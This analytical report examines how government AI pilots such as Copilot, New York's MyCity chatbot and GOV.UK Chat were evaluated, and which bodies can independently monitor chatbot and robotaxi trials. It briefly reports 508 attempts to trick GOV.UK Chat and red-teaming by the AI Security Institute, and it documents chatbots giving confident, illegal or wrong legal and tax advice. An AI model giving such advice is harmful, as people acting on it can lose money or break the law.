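Australia's government tested Copilot in more than 50 agencies. According to its *Evaluation findings*, participants thought Copilot saved them around an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. Checking and correcting what Copilot wrote reduced some of the benefit, and up to 7% said it added time to their work.

The Australian government surveyed people before they used Copilot, which the British government had not done. But 1,556 people answered the first survey and only 831 answered the last, and those who lost interest may have been the most likely to drop out. An outside consultancy, Nous Group, ran the focus groups and some of the interviews, but most of the evidence was still what users believed.

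About 65% of managers said productivity had risen across their team, a more encouraging view than that of the six British colleagues. However, 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work Copilot had produced, so they could notice that their team was getting more done but would struggle to say why.

The largest British claim came from a trial of coding assistants among more than 1,000 technical staff, who reported saving 56 minutes a day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the results by talking of a "£45bn jackpot". The official report on the trial acknowledged that staff may have counted the same minutes under more than one task and been too optimistic. The trial also couldn't follow individuals from one survey to the next.

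### New York's MyCity chatbot

A civil servant can often spot the problem in a bad draft from Copilot, but someone who asks a government chatbot about the law usually can't tell when the answer is wrong, because they don't already know the answer.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". At a panel discussion in March 2024, the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, said that the chatbot had "garnered trust". Rakesh Malhotra, co-founder of Nuvalence, which had worked on the chatbot with Kim's office, praised officials for always asking how to "get to yes" and told the audience to expect some bumps.

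Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, then asked it questions a small business might have. The chatbot told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, though the third is allowed in rare cases, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The chatbot also failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

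The reporters chose their own questions, so their test can't measure how often the chatbot was wrong, but it does show that anyone at City Hall with a list of common legal questions could have found the same errors before the launch. Kim had told the panel that government must not lose the public's trust "even one time".

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. According to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, he conceded that it was wrong in some areas but argued that new technology has to go into a real environment. The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

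City staff later improved some of the chatbot's answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. In March 2025 they extended it from business to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and still did not answer accurately and consistently. The audit covered the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million. The agency responsible disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

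In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February it was offline, with a notice on its web page that the beta test had ended. Mamdani had a political stake of his own, since he was blaming Adams for a $12 billion budget gap, to which the chatbot had contributed little. But the reporters and the comptroller's auditors had already reached similar conclusions.

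The test had lasted more than two years. Adams's argument about real environments would be stronger if the city had said at the start what accuracy it was aiming for and what result would make it end the test.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, answers questions using guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and later ran two public pilots. The first gave 10,136 people a web version, and the second gave 641 people a version inside the government's phone app for four weeks.

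The headline result was accuracy, which rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. The tools included a language model acting as judge, according to the unit's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team scored 1,084 answers by hand in the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot.

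An answer passed only if it met every standard for published guidance, and failures were often answers that covered part of the question, so the 90% pass rate is more impressive than it sounds. But the unit's summary of the pilots doesn't separate incomplete answers from those that would have led someone to break a rule, and that difference matters a great deal for safety.

The unit also reported that the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. Refusing difficult questions can raise a chatbot's accuracy, so an accuracy figure is more informative alongside the share of questions answered.

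The satisfaction figures are much less reliable. The unit reported that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, apparently based on 45 survey replies, from 7% of the people in the app pilot. Even if the people who replied were typical, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%.

The claim about speed also goes further than the evidence. The unit's first headline finding was that the chatbot gives people answers faster. In its transparency record for the tool, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the unit reported that user research had shown the chatbot to be faster and easier than browsing the website, but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Search is the more useful benchmark because most people looking for a fact on a large website would use the search box.

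During the pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate or harmful answers, and the Government Digital Service said its safeguards stopped them all. The count includes only the attempts that the team recognised. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also tried to break the system and found it resilient, but warned that no one could guarantee to stop every attempt. The institute belongs to the same department as the Government Digital Service, so it is not fully independent.

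### What the supplier did, and what happened after launch

Anthropic makes the Claude models that GOV.UK Chat runs on. It advised the British team on using its products and supplied engineering support, but no outside company had access to data for developing the chatbot, according to the Government Digital Service. Anthropic therefore had little opportunity to influence the accuracy figures.

The unit had a larger stake than the supplier in one respect, because it had designed the chatbot and then judged it. The project was also one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a group of flagship schemes. At the time of the app pilot, the unit's test questions and model answers were not public, so outsiders could not repeat the grading or check the unit's statement that the chatbot did better on government questions than popular commercial assistants.

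On 26 March 2026 the unit made the chatbot available in the app without publicity, to watch how people used it. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot. If the chatbot answered 88% of those questions and 10% of its answers were inadequate, people received about 1,300 inadequate answers in seven weeks. That number could grow quickly, because the app had 563,000 registered users by the launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

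An outside test soon followed in May, when the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, asked the chatbot a range of common tax questions. It got a good answer about savings interest. But when it asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise. That can be badly wrong, because the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, the chatbot gave a confident "No" before suggesting that they check the threshold. That answer is right only if the person's other income doesn't take them over £35,000.

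LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) put the chatbot's accuracy on tax below 90%, while noting that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Both this result and the government's could be right, because accuracy can be lower on one topic than on average across all topics. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch.

In August, three months after the official launch, the unit still called the chatbot "an experimental AI tool" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). By its operator's description, it is still a public trial, although anyone with the app can use it.

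### Accurate according to whom?

The British team checks every fact against the government's own website. This is a sensible way to catch a chatbot that makes things up, but a chatbot that repeated an outdated or misleading page would pass.

The American government's chatbot shows why that could matter. America.gov launched on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some people suspected that the administration had interfered, but the chatbot went on correcting other claims by the president, and the change could have been a routine decision to keep a government service out of politics. Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 health questions and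 got both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, 2026).

If an evaluator had scored only the questions that America.gov answered, the site's score would not have dropped when it stopped answering the election question. An operator with a political stake can at any time change what its chatbot will discuss, so test results from launch day may not apply a week later.

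### Value and safety

Most of these trials were designed to measure value. The table shows each trial's findings on wrong answers, the closest any of them came to measuring safety.

| Trial | Main evidence of value | Evidence on wrong answers | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government Copilot | Users' estimates of time saved | Concerns that users raised | Users |
| Business and Trade Copilot | Diaries and a few timed tasks | 22% of respondents had noticed false information; accuracy scores on set tasks | Users; an analyst who marked blind |
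| Work and Pensions Copilot | Survey answers from users and non-users | Users' ratings of meeting notes | Users |
| Australian Copilot | Surveys and interviews | Participants' reports of inaccuracy | Users |
| MyCity | Officials' statements | Specific illegal advice; inconsistent answers | Reporters and city auditors |
| GOV.UK Chat | Surveys and timed tasks | About 10% of answers not fully accurate | The unit's experts and automated tools; LITRG on tax |

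The 22% in the second row is the share of people who noticed at least one false statement during the pilot, not an error rate. Another 43% said they hadn't, and most of the rest were unsure or left the question blank. People can't report errors they miss, so the figure would fall if users checked less carefully. That may have happened, since people spent less time checking about half of the emails they wrote with Copilot than they otherwise would have, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Perhaps the drafts needed less checking, but the department didn't test that.

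The GOV.UK Chat team graded answers far more systematically than anyone else in the table, but none of its six criteria measures how much harm a wrong answer could do. An answer that gives the wrong opening hours and one that costs someone thousands of pounds in tax would each count as one inaccurate answer. Five of the criteria cover whether an answer is accurate, complete, relevant, reliable and based on official guidance. The sixth is "reputational safety", which means protection against inappropriate or inaccurate content and is named after the risk to the government.

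None of the evaluations reported what happened to people who acted on a wrong answer. The British team came closest, because it analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot and had 15 people keep diaries for a week, so it could learn something about what they did next. But someone who gave a house to their sister because of a wrong answer might not hear from the tax authority for a year or more. Tracing a tax bill back to a chatbot would be difficult, especially since GOV.UK Chat tells people not to enter personal information and filters out what they do enter. It would be easier to ask volunteers to make a real claim or fill in a real form with the chatbot's help, and then check the result.

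### Were the pilots only meant to guide purchasing?

In *An evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft Copilot 365 trial*, the Department for Work and Pensions said that its research should inform decisions on investment, training and policy. That is a broader purpose than deciding whether to buy office software, which officials can argue doesn't call for the standards of a drug trial.

This is a good argument for a cheap tool. Suppose a licence costs £20 a month and an hour of staff time costs £30. The licence pays for itself if it saves 40 minutes a month, or about two minutes per working day. The purchase would still make sense if users had exaggerated their 26 minutes more than tenfold, provided they use the time well and don't make costly mistakes. Departments also learned from the pilots which tasks suit Copilot and how much training people need, and a rough survey is adequate for both.

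This argument is weaker as a defence of the claims that followed. A figure of 1,130 person-years needs stronger evidence than a decision to buy a licence, and ministers didn't present the result as a rough guide for buyers. The argument also doesn't cover every trial. Markson reported that, according to the official report, the trial of coding assistants would not influence procurement. Trials did not always offer the benefit of speed either, since the Department for Work and Pensions finished its surveys in March 2025 but did not publish its evaluation until January 2026.

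Better evidence need not have taken longer. When more people want a licence than can have one, a department can allocate the licences by lottery and survey both groups on the same day. The people who miss out are just as keen as those who get one, so the department doesn't have to adjust for enthusiasm. People would still be reporting their own time, but the department could also measure outcomes such as how many cases each group closed or how many letters it had to correct.

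The argument is weakest for chatbots that serve the public, because their errors can harm people who never used them. A department that buys a disappointing office assistant loses the price of the licences. Waiters could have lost money if employers had acted on MyCity's answer that they could take workers' tips.

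## Who can check a trial from outside, and with what powers?

The reporters who exposed the MyCity chatbot's bad legal advice could only type in questions and read the answers. They couldn't see what it had told other people or switch it off. Some outside monitors can demand a company's records or take its vehicles off the road, but none has all the powers it would need.

### Five tests of independence

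Five questions help to show whether a monitor could act against the wishes of the organisation it checks:

- Who pays it?
- Who appoints it?
- Does it see the raw data, or only what the operator passes on?
- May it publish without the operator's consent?
- Can it stop the trial?

The table applies these tests to the main kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Who pays | Who appoints | Raw data | Publishes without consent | Can stop the trial |
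|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee (medicine) | The trial's sponsor | The sponsor or its steering committee | Yes | No; it reports to the sponsor | No; it recommends |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | US taxpayers | The president, with Senate approval | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes | No |
| NHTSA | US taxpayers | The president, with Senate approval | Yes, on demand | Yes, except confidential business information | Partly, through recalls |
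| California DMV | The state | The governor | What its permit rules require | Yes, except trade secrets | Yes, within California |
| UK statutory inspectors (planned) | UK taxpayers | The Transport Secretary | Yes, once their powers begin | Untested | No; ministers can |
| EU market surveillance authority | A member state | The member state | Yes, on demand or by inspection | Partly | Yes |
| Public audit office | Taxpayers | Usually the legislature, sometimes voters | Yes, for government records | Yes | No |
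| Reporters and academics | Employers, donors or grants | Nobody outside their own institutions | Only what is public or shared with them | Yes | No |
| Auditor hired by the operator | The operator | The operator | What the contract allows | Only if the contract allows it | No |

California's DMV has strong formal powers, but a regulator can't make much use of its power to stop a trial if it doesn't know what happened. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permits the day after the 2023 crash. It took three weeks because it first had to learn from another agency that the car had dragged a woman.

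### Data monitoring committees

In medicine, a data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results while it is still running. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed the idea in 1967, because the people who designed and ran a trial couldn't be fully objective about early signs of trouble. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how such committees should work. It was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

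The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually helps choose the members and pays them. Most are clinicians, and one should be a statistician. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also treats strong views on the treatment as a conflict and advises against appointing people who hold them.

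A written charter sets out when the committee will meet and what it will see. At each interim look, a statistician shows the members how each group of patients is doing. The sponsor may attend an open session on topics such as recruitment and missing data, but it has to leave before the members see the comparison between groups. Because the sponsor hasn't seen the results, it can change the trial without arousing suspicion, as IDx could.

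Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false finding. If a treatment is useless and researchers test it once at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test it at five evenly spaced looks and stop as soon as one appears to show an effect, the chance is about 14%. Stopping rules correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under one common rule for five looks, researchers can stop at the first look only if chance alone would give such a result about once in 100,000 trials. By the last look, about once in 25 is enough.

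Committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone replacement therapy, stopped one of its trials early on its committee's advice, after the number of breast cancers crossed a limit set in advance.

However, the committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the decision. The committee's written report may be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue. American regulations require a committee only for some emergency research conducted without patients' consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

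### Could a robotaxi trial have one?

No driverless taxi service or government chatbot trial appears to have had a data monitoring committee. AI trials can have outside oversight, as the second AI Consult trial did with its safety board. Uber said it had formed an independent safety review board after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, according to FreeLists' *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*. But that board's stated job was to identify potential risks, whereas a data monitoring committee checks results at fixed times against limits agreed beforehand.

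A robotaxi service is harder to monitor in this way than a drug trial. The service has no randomly chosen comparison group and no planned end, and nobody can keep the results from the operator, which learns of crashes as they happen. A committee could still agree on a stopping rule before the service starts.

Suppose human drivers would have four serious crashes over the distance a new fleet will drive in its first year, and the committee will recommend a pause if the fleet reaches seven. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would reach seven by chance about 11% of the time. A fleet twice as dangerous would reach it about 69% of the time. Raising the limit to nine would reduce the false alarms to 2%, but the committee would then miss the dangerous fleet more often than it caught it. An operator that picked the limit after seeing the crashes could justify almost any number, so the committee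 would have to set the limit beforehand.

A chatbot trial could use a similar rule. Graders would check a random sample of answers each week, and the department would suspend the chatbot if too many of the answers would lead someone to break the law or lose money.

### The NTSB in Tempe

The NTSB, which investigates accidents, has five members and can issue subpoenas, according to PolicyRisk. Other agencies can't take part in its decision about the cause of an accident, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *TITLE 49*. They also can't require it to get their approval for its recommendations before it sends them to Congress, under OpenJurist's *49 USC 1113*. The members are less secure in their jobs. President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown then sued.

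The board's best-known investigation of automated driving concerns the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with an Uber operator behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator, rather than emergency braking, to avoid such a collision. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

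The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her own phone was in her purse. They could not have checked this through interviews alone. The car's data showed that she hadn't touched the tablet around the time of the crash. According to the NTSB, records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip.

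The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

Uber's crash record would not have revealed these problems. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. Anyone who saw only those figures might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

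Some of the evidence came from companies with a stake in what it showed. Volvo had built the car and ran simulations to see whether its own emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving, would have helped. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB published that assumption with the result, so readers can take it into account.

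### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it needs help from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board can make a company with useful expertise a "party" to an investigation. The company's engineers join the work and check the factual report, but its lawyers may not take part. The company can also propose findings, which the board makes public, but it has no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

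This arrangement gives investigators expertise they couldn't afford to employ, but a party can still withhold information. Boeing was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded in 1996. It later emerged that the company had withheld a study of vapour in the fuel tanks of military 747s. The NTSB then commissioned a review from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended ways to strengthen the party system.

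### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

After Tempe, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated driving on public roads, and to evaluate what the companies sent. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers hadn't agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to improve transparency and safety.

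In April 2026, more than six years after the request, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. It described many of the voluntary reports as lacking meaningful safety information. It also listed NTSB's two recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response, although NTSB (2019) had asked the state to reply within 90 days.

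Transport companies usually adopt the board's recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Uber, for example, began setting up a safety management system before the board finished its investigation. The board seems to have had less influence over the two governments than over Uber.

The NTSB insists on openness in these exchanges. It warned Arizona and Uber that it would treat a reply marked confidential as a failure to reply.

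### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. Waymo said its system had detected the child and slowed the car, according to The Washington Times (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video from a school security camera as well as from the car. It confirms that the car braked from 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The car's speed inside the slower zone could therefore matter a good deal, but the account doesn't give it.

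The video also led the NTSB to describe the scene differently from NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the crash, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed in front of it, behind an SUV that was also in the queue. A careful driver might well expect children to get out of a line of cars outside a school in the morning, so the difference could affect how investigators judge Waymo's driving.

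The board has not yet determined the cause. Its final reports are thorough but slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's other Waymo investigation to take one to two years.

### School buses in Austin

That other investigation concerns Waymos that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one incident on 12 January. The Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while children were boarding.

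Video from the bus showed the Waymo's movements, but investigators needed the company's records to find out what the worker had answered. The video also showed five human drivers passing the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be right, but what happened at one bus stop isn't enough evidence to tell.

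The school district could gather evidence without Waymo's help because its buses had cameras. It documented 19 violations, and reporters at a local television station found at least six more in Atlanta, according to School Bus Fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company kept operating. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about driverless car companies' use of remote workers.

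### Who can force a change?

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can compel changes. It can demand documents and sworn answers, fine companies that don't comply, and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A company can challenge the order in court, so most recalls are voluntary. A robotaxi recall is often a software update, and the cars may never leave service.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over the school buses, after it had updated their software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is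 encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without getting a citation.

Members of the public can prompt NHTSA to act. In September 2026 someone asked the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review 16 days later. It must now decide whether to grant or deny the request. NHTSA can demand the logs that would show how often the cars speed, which the petitioner can't calculate from three videos.

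California is in a stronger position than NHTSA because companies need its permission to operate, while NHTSA usually acts only once a vehicle is on the road. California's DMV can suspend or restrict a permit if it considers the cars an unreasonable risk, and the company then has to show that it should get the permit back. The DMV can also limit a restriction to the specific problem, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways but not other roads. Its decisions don't apply in Texas or Arizona.

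### Britain's new inspectors

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers will authorise self-driving vehicles and be able to suspend or withdraw that authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it should have provided. A named individual responsible for the company's information can be prosecuted too. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury.

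These powers depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward permits for small passenger pilots to spring 2026. On that timetable, the first pilots could begin more than a year before the full safeguards take effect.

The inspectors will be less separate from government than the NTSB is. The Transport Secretary appoints them, and the Secretary's department announced the early pilots with a forecast that self-driving vehicles could create 38,000 jobs. Inspectors who criticised the department's authorisation decisions would be criticising the minister who appointed them.

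### Europe's rules on real-world testing

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, before testing the system on people in real-world conditions. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test may last six months and can be extended once for six more.

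Participants generally have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can demand information, inspect without notice, and suspend or end the test. These are stronger protections than MyCity's users had, although the rules would cover a chatbot only if it counted as high-risk. The rules largely exclude driverless cars, which have their own EU legislation.

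However, outsiders may not learn that a test is happening. Developers must register their tests, but the public can see the entries only if the developer agrees, which makes selective publication possible.

The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They should have little effect until 2 December 2027, when the postponed requirements for most high-risk systems begin, because developers can avoid a formal test by putting a system into use before then.

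### Public auditors, reporters and academics

Public auditors are well placed to check a government trial because they can see the department's records. Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons, so ministers cannot instruct them. The office can examine whether a department got value for money, but it cannot judge whether the policy was a good idea. For its 2024 report on AI in government, it surveyed public bodies about their use of AI. Such a survey can show how widespread pilots are, but not whether a particular chatbot gives good answers.

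Auditors usually report late and can't enforce their recommendations. New York City's comptroller reported on MyCity more than two years after the chatbot's launch, and the agency rejected every recommendation. The comptroller, Brad Lander, had run for mayor that year while Mayor Adams was in office, so he had a political stake in the findings. However, the reporters' earlier tests support his findings.

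Reporters and academics can move much faster, but only where the system or its data is open to the public. Anyone can put 50 tax questions to a government chatbot, but outsiders can't test an assistant that only civil servants use or replay a robotaxi's decision at a junction. The insurers' institute could check Waymo's crash rate only because federal rules made the crash reports public and Waymo chose to publish its mileage.

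### Promoters and small staffs

A regulator can have a conflict of interest too. In July 2026 NHTSA was writing safety requirements for automated vehicles as part of a broader effort to get more of them on the road, Claims Journal reported. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement, which would help Tesla's Cybercab, and it is also inquiring into whether Tesla treated some existing standards as inapplicable to that car, according to the NHTSA notice.

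The two jobs can be compatible. A rule about pedals makes little sense for a car that nobody drives, so dropping it need not compromise safety. The agency has also opened investigations into Tesla and Waymo this year. But officials who have promised more driverless cars will find it awkward to conclude that the leading ones are unsafe. Utah's prescription pilot has the same problem, because the department that announced it also oversees it.

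Regulators also need enough people to use their powers. More than a quarter of NHTSA's staff reportedly left in 2025, while robotaxi fleets were growing quickly. An agency with too few engineers may have to accept a company's own analysis of its logs, even if it has the legal right to demand the logs.

### Can a company pay for its own monitor?

An auditor hired by the operator has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may lose it the next contract. The operator can also limit what the auditor examines, as Cruise did when its law firm reviewed the company's dealings with regulators but not the safety of its cars.

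There is still a good case for making companies pay, because they profit from the trial and public agencies may never have enough staff to follow every software update. Company funding also seems less dangerous than company control, judging by what Nejstgaard and colleagues found in clinical trials.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also easier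 to measure than a robotaxi's judgment.

Under a similar arrangement for AI trials, the operator would pay into a fund and the regulator would choose the monitor. The monitor would receive logs directly from the system, before anyone at the company could select from them. The operator would get a few weeks to correct errors and identify real trade secrets, but it could not block publication or end the contract over findings it disliked. The monitor could recommend pausing the trial, and the regulator would decide.

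Companies would object to the cost, and a small developer might struggle to pay it. A monitor that worked with the same engineers for years could grow too sympathetic to them, so the regulator would need to rotate monitors. California could write these terms into its permits for driverless vehicles, and a government department could write them into a chatbot contract. But the department would also have to let the monitor publish results that embarrassed its own ministers.
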